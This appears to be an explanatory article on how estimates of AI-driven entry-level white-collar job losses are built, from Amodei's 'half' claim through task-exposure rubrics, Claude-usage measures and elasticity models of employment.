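# Estimates of the Share of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs at Risk from AI: How They Are Made and Tested

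## The claim that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go

Since 2025, economists, AI companies and journalists have published estimates of how many entry-level white-collar jobs artificial intelligence could eliminate. Entry-level jobs are those people normally take at the start of a career, and white-collar work means management, professional, sales and office work, as opposed to manual work and in-person service. The best-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Eighteen months later, people still cite the figure, but they use it to mean quite different things.

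### What Amodei has said

The Axios column that carried the interview, *Behind the Curtain*, does not put the sentence about half of entry-level white-collar jobs in quotation marks. "Wipe out" is the columnists' wording for what he told them. His closest direct quotation describes a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". The columnists call this one very possible scenario.

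In the column's scenario, AI companies keep improving their models until they match or beat people at more and more tasks, while the government says little and most workers do not notice. Employers then see what they could save and, more or less together, stop creating jobs, stop filling vacancies, and finally replace people they already employ. The hiring cuts would affect newcomers before anyone was dismissed, which is one reason to worry about entry-level jobs in particular. Amodei also expected companies to move from using AI to help workers to using it to do the work, perhaps within a couple of years.

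The columnists put the possible losses in the tens of millions without showing how they reached that number. The column contains no count of entry-level jobs and no method for estimating how many jobs employers would cut based on what a model can do.

Amodei defended the prediction at length in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He starts with farming, where machines first made farmers faster, then took over whole parts of the work while farmers did more of what remained. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and people moved to factories and later to offices. He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course and gives four reasons.

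One reason he gives is speed: in two years coding models went from struggling with a single line to writing nearly all the code for some engineers, and labour markets adjust more slowly than that. Another is breadth. A young analyst pushed out of finance could once have moved to consulting or law, which call for similar general abilities, but AI is improving at all of them at once and would also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He therefore calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He adds that AI is matching lower levels of cognitive ability first, so it threatens people of lower cognitive ability, who cannot simply retrain. Finally, tasks that machines couldn't do used to leave work for people, but AI companies now close these gaps quickly by collecting examples of the failures and training the next model on them.

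These serious arguments are mostly about what happens to people after they lose their jobs. Breadth explains why a displaced junior lawyer may struggle to find other work. Speed explains why the transition would hurt, though Amodei concedes that speed alone does not stop employment from recovering eventually. The point about gaps does bear on how many jobs are lost, but it doesn't establish whether the share is a fifth or a half. The ladder argument has a further weakness as a reason to expect *entry-level* jobs to go first, because a first-year associate at a law firm lacks experience but not necessarily ability.

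Amodei also answers objections. His range of one to five years already allows for companies adopting new technology slowly, since he suspects that AI able to do most or all jobs will exist in much less than five years. He thinks physical work may shelter people until AI speeds up robotics, and he is less sure about jobs that need a human touch. Another objection is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even small costs of dealing with them could make the trade not worthwhile, and wages could be very low.

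So the date has a rationale of sorts, but the figure of half does not. Neither the interview nor the essay's chapter on the economy contains a calculation of it. The chapter also omits the unemployment forecast, and the "10–20%" it mentions is a possible rate of economic growth. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes scenarios that Anthropic published for the US job market, but they came sixteen months after the interview and belong with the question of dates.

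The wording of the claim has varied as it has been repeated. In the essay, Amodei recalls predicting that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and elsewhere he writes of them being "disrupted". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted a sentence stating that AI "will disrupt" half, rather than "could". Fortune (2026), covering the same essay, wrote of jobs that "will be eliminated". The difference matters because an employer who rebuilds a job around AI but keeps the person in it has disrupted the job without eliminating it. Many readers also missed that Amodei agreed in January 2026 that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

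In May 2026 Amodei changed his emphasis, but perhaps little else. At an event in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. This applies the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led to more coal use in total. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented the remarks as a change of narrative, but the same example, with the same tenfold arithmetic, is already in the January essay. There it describes the middle phase of the farming story, before machines do almost everything. In New York Amodei also added almost at once that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "big disruption".

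Amodei renewed his warnings in June in an essay on policy, published with a company framework for dealing with job displacement. Business Today (2026) quoted him as saying that "significant enduring job loss" may be intrinsic to the technology. Coverage such as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) concentrated on his remedies, including incentives for keeping employees and, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a universal basic income. According to Fortune (2026), he told readers that he gives these warnings so that policymakers and companies have the best chance to adapt. That is a fair reason to speak before the evidence is in, and a warning can be worth heeding without a calculation behind it. But Anthropic (2026) wrote in the framework that some displacement may be unavoidable, "though we cannot say how much", which is hard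 to reconcile with "half" being a worked-out estimate.

The June essay is the fullest first-hand statement since January. Two outlets reported newer remarks second-hand on 7 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), he said that risks to employment could affect how fast AI is rolled out in the United States, and he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry. *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇, gives a slightly stronger version, in which deployment may need to slow because of job risks and a verifiable worldwide pause in development is worth trying for, however unlikely. Neither report contains a new estimate of job losses. The idea is not entirely new, since Anthropic's June framework already supported government measures to manage the pace of displacement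 if disruption reached the level of a recession, with unemployment at about 10%.

Much of the remaining coverage repeats the 2025 figure. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026), published in November 2026, omits "entry-level" from its headline, though the page's summary keeps it. That omission can make the claim more than ten times as large, as the headcounts below show. Later that month, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) presented the five-year warning as news, which moves the apparent deadline from May 2030, five years after the original warning, to late 2031.

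### Four claims that sound alike

Five terms help distinguish the different readings of "half". A *task* is one of the activities that make up an occupation, such as reconciling accounts or answering customers' emails. Researchers usually take their lists of tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. *Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up substantially. It doesn't show whether jobs will disappear, and an exposed occupation might even grow. *Automation* means that AI does a task in place of a worker, and *augmentation* means that AI helps a worker do it. A law firm, for example, can give a model to its junior lawyers or use the same model instead of hiring them. *Displacement* is the loss of jobs, or of openings for new workers, because AI does the work.

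In an invented example, an occupation has 100,000 junior bookkeepers. Their work consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and AI can do six of them. Employers respond by cutting 10,000 posts. Of the 10,000 people who would have held those posts, 5,000 find other work, 3,000 go back to college or stop looking, and 2,000 are unemployed. Four different figures could accurately describe this event. AI can do 60% of the tasks. If a researcher calls an occupation "exposed" once AI can do more than half of its tasks, 100% of the jobs are exposed. But only 10% of the jobs have gone, and 2% of the workforce is unemployed.

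Studies report figures about both tasks and jobs, sometimes on the same page. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, mention a test in which AI systems matched or outperformed up to 47% of industry professionals on a set of economically valuable tasks. That result is about tasks, although the figure is close to the claimed half of jobs. Their own finding, based on records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, is a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22–25 in AI-exposed occupations, concentrated where AI automates work rather than augmenting it. A relative decline is a gap between groups of workers, which can open even while both groups are growing, and nobody can turn it into a national number of lost jobs without a headcount.

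The unemployment rate is an even less direct measure of lost jobs. It counts people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have recently looked for it. "20% of people don't have jobs" cannot be taken literally as a forecast, because roughly 40% of American adults have no job today, most of them retired, studying, ill or looking after someone. The official rate also leaves out people who have given up looking. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) reports that the rate for recent graduates rose by nearly two percentage points when it included those who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed.

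Entry-level openings can shrink while unemployment hardly moves. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, and in the same analysis he noted softer hiring of young workers in exposed roles (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*). Whether losing half of entry-level jobs would be enough to produce unemployment of 10–20% depends heavily on how many such jobs there are.

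### Which jobs to count

Amodei has never defined the jobs he means. The 2025 column mentions only technology, finance, law and consulting, "especially entry-level gigs". No US agency publishes a count of entry-level jobs, so researchers use proxies.

The most common way to identify entry-level workers is by age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use workers aged 22 to 25, the years in which many people take a first job after college. Age is useful because employers record it and nobody can redefine it. But this age band can include a 25-year-old who has worked in the same office since leaving school, and it misses a 35-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer. Fairlie and Wu look instead at recent college graduates. That is closer to the popular picture of a white-collar beginner, but it leaves out people who enter office work without a degree and includes graduates who wait tables.

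Other researchers use online career profiles, such as those on LinkedIn. Data companies collect the profiles and assign each position a seniority label, based largely on the job title. These labels identify entry-level jobs more directly than age does, since a junior analyst can be any age. The profiles also name the employer, which allows comparisons between companies. But people write their own profiles, and some inflate their titles or update them late. Others never make a profile, and clerical workers are less likely to have one than consultants.

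A third measure is the amount of experience employers ask for in job advertisements. Advertisements respond quickly and show demand for newcomers before it appears in payrolls, but a single advertisement can cover twenty posts or none. Employers may also change the requirements for an existing post. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*, reported findings from the consultancy PwC that entry-level work has turned into something young workers cannot get. If a company starts asking for three years' experience for a post it used to fill with graduates, the number of entry-level advertisements falls by one, but the post still exists. It would be wrong to count this as a lost job, even though new graduates can no longer get it.

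The usual definition of white-collar work combines two of the five broad occupational groups used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US government's main source of employment figures. The first is management, professional and related occupations, which had roughly 70 million workers in the Bureau's 2024 household survey. The second is sales and office occupations, which had roughly 30 million. Total employment was about 161 million. The definition is broad, counting nurses and schoolteachers as professionals and supermarket cashiers as sales workers.

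The survey's standard age bands are 20–24, with about 14 million workers, and 25–34, with about 36 million, so the payroll study's 22–25 band overlaps both. White-collar workers are about 62% of everyone employed. Applying that share to workers aged 20–24 gives just under 9 million white-collar workers, but the true number must be lower because workers of that age are more likely than older ones to have restaurant and other service jobs.

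| Definition | Approximate US headcount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| White-collar, all ages | 100 million | Mostly experienced workers |
| White-collar, ages 20–24 | Under 9 million | Misses older beginners, includes cashiers |
| White-collar, ages 20–34 | 30 million | Includes many people well into a career |
| Junior by seniority label | No official count | Depends on titles that people give themselves |
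| Little experience asked for in the advertisement | No official count; about 7 million openings of every kind in mid-2026 | Counts openings rather than jobs |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the work experience that people typically need to enter each occupation, but this is little help in counting entry-level jobs. Accountants, for example, need no previous experience in a related job, so a count on this basis would include every accountant in the country, even those with decades of experience.

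The definition of "entry-level" can affect the estimate more than any later refinement. Half of all white-collar jobs is about 50 million, while half of those held by people aged 20–24 is under 4.5 million. The Axios columnists wrote in 2025 that AI could wipe out "tens of millions of jobs" in a very short period. White-collar job losses among workers in their early twenties alone cannot reach that number, so either the losses extend to people well into their careers or the phrase is too strong.

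Age combined with occupation seems the least bad choice for a headcount, because surveys and payrolls record both fairly consistently from month to month. Profiles and job advertisements are better for checking whether employers are cutting back on hiring beginners in particular.

### The steps of an estimate

With the jobs chosen, an estimate is a short multiplication:

*jobs lost = jobs counted × share of their work exposed × share of exposed work that turns into lost jobs*

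For the invented bookkeepers this is 100,000 × 60% × one sixth, or 10,000. A forecast adds a date, and a forecast that deserves belief has also survived a comparison with the record. In order, the steps are these:

1. **Count the jobs.** Choose the occupations and the stand-in for "entry-level", and write down the number of people. A percentage without this number could refer to 9 million jobs or 100 million.
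2. **Score the work.** Go through the tasks of each occupation and judge how many of them AI could do or speed up substantially. The answer depends on which AI the scorer has in mind, today's or one that somebody expects in 2028.
3. **Convert exposed work into lost jobs.** This is where optimists and pessimists part company. Bookkeepers who work twice as fast can serve the same clients with half the staff, or serve twice as many clients if cheaper bookkeeping brings them in.
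4. **Set a date.** A model may be able to do the work years before most employers rely on it. Amodei's range of one to five years is a judgement about this delay, added to a guess about when the technology will be ready.
5. **Check against data.** Compare the forecast with what has happened to employment in exposed jobs, and with what would probably have happened without AI. Amodei's period runs to May 2030, and the columnists who interviewed him expected the change to come gradually and then suddenly. On that pattern a quiet first year proves little. But someone who forecasts a late, steep fall ought to say in advance which early figures would count against it, since otherwise no data before 2030 could.

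## Scoring how much of a job AI can do

In the bookkeeping example, AI could do six tasks out of ten. For a real occupation, someone has to decide which tasks AI can do, and a national estimate requires labeling about 19,000 tasks. Most economists use a rubric, or scoring guide, from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024). Other researchers have since re-run it with newer models or combined it with records of what people use AI for. The results differ enough to move tens of millions of workers in or out of the "exposed" group.

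### The halving test

A scorer takes one O*NET task at a time and asks whether a worker with access to a language model could finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that AI had helped. Each task gets one of three labels:

- **E0, no exposure:** the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
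- **E1, direct exposure:** the model on its own, in an ordinary chat window, at least halves the time.
- **E2, exposure through software:** the model on its own does not halve the time, but somebody could build software on top of it that would.

Raters also had a label E3 for tasks that depend on images, which Eloundou and colleagues merge with E2 in their analysis.

"GPTs are GPTs" concedes that its 50% threshold for time savings is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers chose it because raters find it easy to apply, and set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates. They found that meeting the threshold corresponded closely to a model, or software built on it, being able to do the core of a task or nearly all of it, so an E1 label indicates much more than minor help from AI.

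Three formulas turn the labels into a score for an occupation:

*alpha = E1*

*beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2*

*zeta = E1 + E2*

E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with each label, with tasks that O*NET lists as core counting twice as much as supplementary ones. Alpha covers only what a chatbot can do unaided. Zeta also counts tasks that need additional software, as if all of that software had been built. Beta gives those tasks half weight because the software requires further investment. Most later studies use beta.

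The result depends heavily on the choice of formula. Based on the human raters' labels, only 3% of US workers have more than half of their tasks exposed under alpha, but up to 49% have at least half exposed under zeta. The 49% covers workers of every age in every kind of job and refers to exposed tasks, not lost jobs, so it measures something different from Amodei's "half", though the numbers are close.

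### Scoring one job by hand

Suppose a supermarket chain employs a junior market research analyst for 40 hours a week. The job and the hours are invented. The last column follows a rubric that *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) updated to cover AI agents that can browse the web, use office software and log in to websites with the worker's password.

| Task | Hours a week | 2023 label | 2026 label |
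|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up findings in reports | 10 | E1 | E1 |
| Collecting competitors' prices from public sources | 8 | E2 | E1 |
| Getting sales figures out of the company's internal systems | 8 | E2 | E2 |
| Cleaning spreadsheets and making charts | 6 | E2 | E1 |
| Meeting store managers to find out what they need | 6 | E0 | E0 |
| Presenting the results in person | 2 | E0 | E0 |

A chatbot of early 2023 could draft a report from notes, but it needed extra software to look up prices or open a spreadsheet. An agent of 2026 can do both, though it may need special connections and permissions to use the company's internal systems. Mouchel and colleagues label a task by its bottleneck, the part that takes most of the worker's time. Presenting stays at E0 even though AI can make the slides, because most of the time goes to standing in front of people and answering them.

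With the 2023 labels, 10 of the 40 hours are E1 and 22 are E2. Alpha is therefore 25%, beta is 25% plus half of 55%, or 52.5%, and zeta is 80%. With the 2026 labels, alpha rises to 60% and beta to 70%. Zeta stays at 80%, even though AI became much better at this job between the two dates, because the 2023 figure already included in full the hours that depended on software nobody had written.

If a scorer counts the six tasks equally instead of weighting them by hours, beta under the 2023 labels falls from 52.5% to about 42%. Many studies classify an occupation as exposed when its score passes 50%, so the choice between these two reasonable methods determines whether this analyst's job counts as exposed.

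All of these scores take the current list of tasks as given. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies often change the whole work process to benefit from a new technology, and that you can learn nothing about a worker from the score for a task they used to do if that task no longer exists. For example, if store managers can query the sales database directly, the chain no longer needs an analyst's weekly report, even though nobody has automated the report.

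### What changes when newer models do the rating

Economists were still using the original scores in 2026. The scores are usually called "GPT-4 ratings", but they apply to even older technology. An early version of GPT-4 did the rating, and it had to imagine a chatbot from the GPT-3.5 family.

Mouchel and colleagues gave their updated rubric to seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and had each model label all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. They also gave the models recent news and research on what AI can do and survey data about working conditions in each occupation, and told them to break every task into parts and find the bottleneck.

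GPT-4 had labelled 13.5% of tasks E1, meaning exposed to AI as it exists, and six of the seven newer models labelled more. But the newer models put only 12–24% of tasks in the categories that need vision or extra software that may not have been built yet, compared with 41.4% for GPT-4.

How many workers count as "exposed" depends on the weight given to E2, which is zero in alpha, a half in beta and one in zeta. The counts below, from Mouchel and colleagues, show how many of about 131 million US workers are in occupations that score above 50%.

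| Weight on E2 | GPT-4's 2023 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (alpha) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| 0.5 (beta) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 (zeta) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

When unbuilt software gets half credit, the totals nearly match, which hides how different the labels are. With no credit, the newer labels more than double the count, and with full credit they reduce it by a third. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight because it depends on what the index is for. That seems correct for an index of the present, but in a forecast for a specific date, the weight naturally means the share of the missing software that will exist by then. It should be near zero when describing today's AI, but anyone estimating losses by 2030 would need a good reason to set it far below one.

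The count also depends on how the researchers prompt the models. When Mouchel and colleagues left out the news, the working conditions and the instruction to look for bottlenecks, the count rose from 39 million workers to 69 million, even with the same seven models and rubric. It is hard to know which figure to believe, because the fuller prompt seems more sensible, but the scores produced without it matched the tasks people use Claude for at least as well. The ranking of tasks is therefore fairly robust, but the overall level, which is used to calculate lost jobs, is not.

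The same team had earlier made a stronger case for giving models evidence in the prompt. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that without evidence, more than 20% of labels changed when they altered only the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. With evidence, fewer than 1.6% changed. Consistent labels can still be wrong, however, and the November paper still has no outside human check on its labels. The team also used fairly small models to judge what much larger ones can do, and their news collection stops in June 2026, so the paper may well understate what AI can do in late 2026.

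*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found the same problem with levels. Eight models scored each task, and their scores differed enough that the study used the average. It also replaced the halving test with an estimate of the fraction of a task's content that current AI could perform. Averaging removes the quirks of single models but not a bias they share. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suspect such a bias, because models asked about AI are likely to repeat the dominant opinions in their training text.

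### Counting what people use AI for

Another approach is to measure what people do with AI rather than what it could do. The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of data releases that match anonymised conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. According to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026), software converts each conversation and each task description into a position in the same mathematical space, then assigns the conversation to the nearest task. Anthropic published five releases covering December 2024 to February 2026. The last three separate consumer use from use through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

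In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used these data to construct *observed exposure*. A task counts only if it passes two filters. It must appear at least 100 times in work-related use, and the 2023 rubric must rate it E1 or E2. A task that passes gets a weight between a half and one:

*weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of its use that is automated*

A task gets a weight of 0.5 if people only work through it together with Claude and 1 if they always hand it over completely. API use counts as handing the task over. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes, with tasks that fail a filter counted as zero.

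This is how the scoring would work for the junior analyst, again with invented usage figures. People automate 40% of their report writing, so its weight is 0.7 and its 10 hours count as 7. They collect competitors' prices only in dialogue with Claude, so those 8 hours count as 4. Companies clean spreadsheets entirely through the API, so all 6 hours count. Work in internal systems appears only 60 times, so it counts as zero, like the meetings and the presentation. The total is 17 hours out of 40, or 42.5%.

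Massenkoff and McCrory found a wide gap between feasible and observed use of AI. In computer and mathematical jobs, the theoretical measure rates 94% of tasks as feasible for AI, but observed exposure is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers reach 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, score zero. For example, the 2023 rubric rates the task of authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory saw no use of Claude for it.

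The gap between feasible and actual use could reflect change that is still to come or obstacles that stand in its way, and the data don't show which. Law, missing software and the need for human checking could all keep use below what is feasible, and some of these obstacles will last longer than others.

Once a task passes a hundred uses, observed exposure counts it for every worker in the occupation, including those who have never opened Claude. A hundred uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies roughly four million records in all. The 75% therefore also shouldn't be read as the share of programmers' work that Claude does. Observed exposure can greatly overstate how much work AI has taken on, even though it misses everything people do with other companies' products.

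The half-weights are also easy to misread. In beta, a half means that somebody still has to build the software, while in observed exposure it means that people already use AI for the task but stay involved. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, warn that the two are not interchangeable. An occupation could score 50% because all of its tasks depend on software that may never be built, or because everyone in it already works with an AI assistant. Those occupations have quite different prospects despite having the same score.

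Observed exposure also does not independently confirm the 2023 rubric, because the rubric is one of its filters. If GPT-4 rated a task E0 in 2023, the task scores zero however many people now use Claude for it. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of Claude use falls on tasks the rubric rates as feasible, so the filter removes little of that use. The 97% figure is decent evidence that the rubric picked out roughly the right tasks. Still, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that a score built partly from theoretical exposure is not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

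### One company's customers

Claude's users differ from the workforce as a whole. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and produce 0.7% of conversations. A task may therefore score zero even if waiters or clerks would willingly give it to AI, because few of them have a subscription.

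Yin and Ogut tested how much the source of usage data affects the results by changing only that source and keeping the rubric and statistical method fixed. They built ten versions of an exposure score, using data from Claude's consumer and enterprise channels at different dates and from Microsoft's Copilot, and related each version to employment after 2022. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. It changed sign every time they replaced consumer data with enterprise data from the same Claude release, so a researcher could find that exposed occupations gained or lost employment depending on which group of Anthropic's customers supplied the data.

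Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to differences in users' occupations. That probably explains a large part of it, but companies on the API tend to automate whole processes, whereas consumers ask for help, so the data from the two channels may also reflect different kinds of use.

They also tried scaling each occupation's usage up or down to match its share of US employment. With Claude data, this correction removed 93% of the estimated relationship between exposure and employment. The correction may go too far. Programmers are over-represented among Claude's users partly because Claude is especially good at programming, and the reweighting removes this real exposure along with the bias. Yin and Ogut therefore treat the raw and corrected estimates as two ends of a range.

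Microsoft researchers have matched conversations with Bing Copilot to occupational activities in a similar way. Copilot's users look more like the workforce, and the same correction removes only 42% of the relationship. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a correlation of more than 0.7 between the Copilot data and the Eloundou scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Two companies with different customers have therefore both found AI use roughly where the rubric predicted it, which is more reassuring than either result alone.

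The bias can spread into other measures. Mouchel and colleagues built one version of their index from the models' labels alone and adjusted another towards recorded Claude use. Without the fuller briefing, average exposure in the best-paid fifth of jobs was 2.9 times that in the worst-paid fifth before the adjustment and 4.7 times after it. They recommend the unadjusted version for describing what AI can do.

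### Scores from abilities and patents

Older indices start from abilities instead of tasks. The best known is by Edward Felten and co-authors. As *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, they asked 2,000 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, whether applications of AI such as image recognition could be used for each of 52 abilities in O*NET, among them oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities for which AI is useful. The researchers then rescaled the results so that the average occupation scores zero. The index can therefore be used to rank occupations but not in the multiplication, because a score such as 1.2 is not a share.

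Michael Webb took pairs of verbs and nouns, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in descriptions of job tasks. His method has the advantage of relying on inventions instead of opinions, but Schaal reports a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's scores and Felten's.

Indices from different periods can disagree about whether low-paid or high-paid jobs are more at risk. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared several indices with wages and found a correlation of −0.56 for the 2017 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, where lower-paid jobs looked more at risk, but +0.42 for the Eloundou scores and +0.54 for Felten's. Much of the difference comes from changes in AI. In 2017 researchers regarded creative work and social skill as barriers to automation, and language models have since overcome a good part of those barriers.

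### How well the scores hold up

Eloundou and colleagues compared their human raters' labels with GPT-4's. The two agreed least about which tasks qualify under alpha, the most cautious formula, which counts only directly exposed tasks (E1). The correlation between their labels was 0.22 for alpha, 0.59 for beta and 0.65 for zeta. They agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but both gave the E1 label to only about 15% of tasks, and two raters assigning E1 at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time.

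Errors partly cancel when researchers average task scores by occupation, and the human and GPT-4 scores are much closer at that level. However, neither set of scores came from people who do the jobs. The human raters were the paper's authors and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models, and they usually did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. Eloundou and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of their method.

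Schaal tested whether the results depend on the wording of the prompt. He had models rate tasks on more basic features, such as how much training data exists and how much the work depends on tacit knowledge, which people find hard to write down. His scores still correlated at 0.72 with the Eloundou scores, which counts in favour of the general method.

Much of this agreement, though, is about physical tasks that AI can't do, such as fixing a roof. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used three models to score occupations by how well AI could learn their tasks through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The correlation with the Eloundou scores was 0.91–0.92 across all tasks, but it fell to 0.38–0.43 when tasks the models judged to be physical were excluded. The study measures something somewhat different from the halving test, so some of the drop is expected. Even so,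 estimates of white-collar losses depend almost entirely on non-physical tasks, where the agreement is weaker.

Mouchel and colleagues found much the same when they compared scores with how people use Claude. A good score should be higher for a task people use Claude for than for one they don't. Across all tasks, GPT-4's 2023 labels ranked such pairs correctly about 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Among tasks those labels already rated as feasible, the figure was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 2026 models reached 64–67% on these tasks, which is clearly better but still far from reliable.

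The 2023 and 2026 scores differ drastically for some occupations. In the version of the 2026 index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted towards Claude use, court reporters fell from 96% to 21% and general paediatricians from 48% to 5%, because the newer models classified most of the work as live and in person. Market research analysts rose from 50% to 89% and paralegals from 53% to 86%. The 2023 scores are therefore probably far too low for junior legal and analytical staff, two groups that appear in most warnings about entry-level work.

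People also use AI for some tasks with low scores. Nearly a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude use are rated unexposed in that adjusted index. One is documenting patients' medical histories, a task of critical care nurses. AI may well help a nurse with the typing when most of the time goes on examining the patient, but a time saving of 30% would not pass the halving test.

The most direct check is to have AI do the work and have experts compare the result with a professional's. The test behind the 47% figure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention is closer to this than any rating of task descriptions. These tests give better evidence of what AI can do, but they apply only to tasks that someone can describe in full and hand over. They don't show how much of a junior employee's week consists of those tasks.

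### Junior posts within an occupation

O*NET has a single entry for market research analysts, so any score based on it is the same for a new analyst and one with twenty years of experience. This may be the most serious defect in estimates for entry-level jobs, and newer models don't fix it.

Eloundou and colleagues get closest to the question with Job Zones, O*NET's five groups of occupations by the education, experience and training they require. No workers in the group that needs the least preparation are in occupations with a beta above 50%, compared with 34.5% in the fourth group and 26.5% in the fifth. So occupations that take long preparation, as many graduate careers do, are more exposed than those that take little. The figures don't show how the exposure of graduates in these occupations compares with that of their bosses.

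Suppose the supermarket chain also has a senior analyst, who spends 20 hours a week in meetings and 10 presenting results. The other 10 hours go to reports (4), competitors' prices (2), internal systems (2) and spreadsheets (2). With the same 2026 labels, the senior's beta is 22.5%, compared with 70% for the junior. If the company employs equal numbers of each, the occupation scores about 46%. A researcher who counts only occupations scoring at least 50% as exposed would classify both analysts as unexposed, even though AI could halve the time needed for most of the junior's work.

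The difference could also go the other way, as in some sales departments, where juniors spend the day talking to customers while their managers write plans and forecasts. But Schaal finds that tacit knowledge matters more in better-paid occupations. If the same holds between ranks within an occupation, which he did not test, published scores will usually be too low for beginners. Someone who needs a figure for a particular junior post can learn more by asking a few people in it how they spend their week and labelling their tasks by hand, and can then report alpha and zeta side by side.

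## Working out how many jobs are lost when tasks are automated

The number of jobs that an occupation with an exposure score of 40% will lose depends on how much working time AI saves and on what employers and their customers do with the saving.

The share of working time saved is usually smaller than the score, because a task passes the halving test even if half the work remains. If an occupation's tasks take equal time and AI halves the time needed for 40% of them, workers save 20% of their hours. They save 40% only if AI does those tasks entirely and nobody spends time instructing or checking it. Most of the calculations below assume this larger saving.

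### From hours saved to jobs

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the effect on employment from two equations:

*output = A × workers*

*price = wage ÷ A*

A is the amount each worker produces. The second equation assumes that competition forces companies to pass on the whole saving, so if each worker produces twice as much, the price halves. The increase in sales then depends on the *demand elasticity*, e, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

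Let A be 1 before AI arrives. When A rises, the price falls by the same factor, and customers buy A^e times as much. But each worker also produces A times as much, so employers need A^e ÷ A times as many workers:

*new employment ÷ old employment = A^(e − 1)*

Bessen's own result is for small changes, where a 1% rise in productivity changes employment by e − 1 per cent. The formula above extends it to large changes, on the assumption that e stays the same however far the price falls.

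If AI saves 40% of labour time, workers need 60 minutes for what used to take 100, so A is 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67. For the 100,000 invented bookkeepers, this gives:

| Demand elasticity (e) | Bookkeeping bought | Bookkeepers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed output) | No change | 60,000 | −40% |
| 0.5 | +29% | 77,000 | −23% |
| 1 | +67% | 100,000 | None |
| 1.5 | +115% | 129,000 | +29% |

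Anyone who reads "40% exposed" as "40% of jobs lost" assumes that customers buy no more bookkeeping when its price drops by 40%.

If AI only halves the time the exposed tasks take, A is 1.25, and the same four elasticities give −20%, −11%, no change and +12%. Most measured productivity gains are about this size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which productivity usually rose by 15–30% in workplace experiments and 20–60% in controlled studies. But most such experiments used tools from 2025 or earlier, and today's agents can take over much longer pieces of work.

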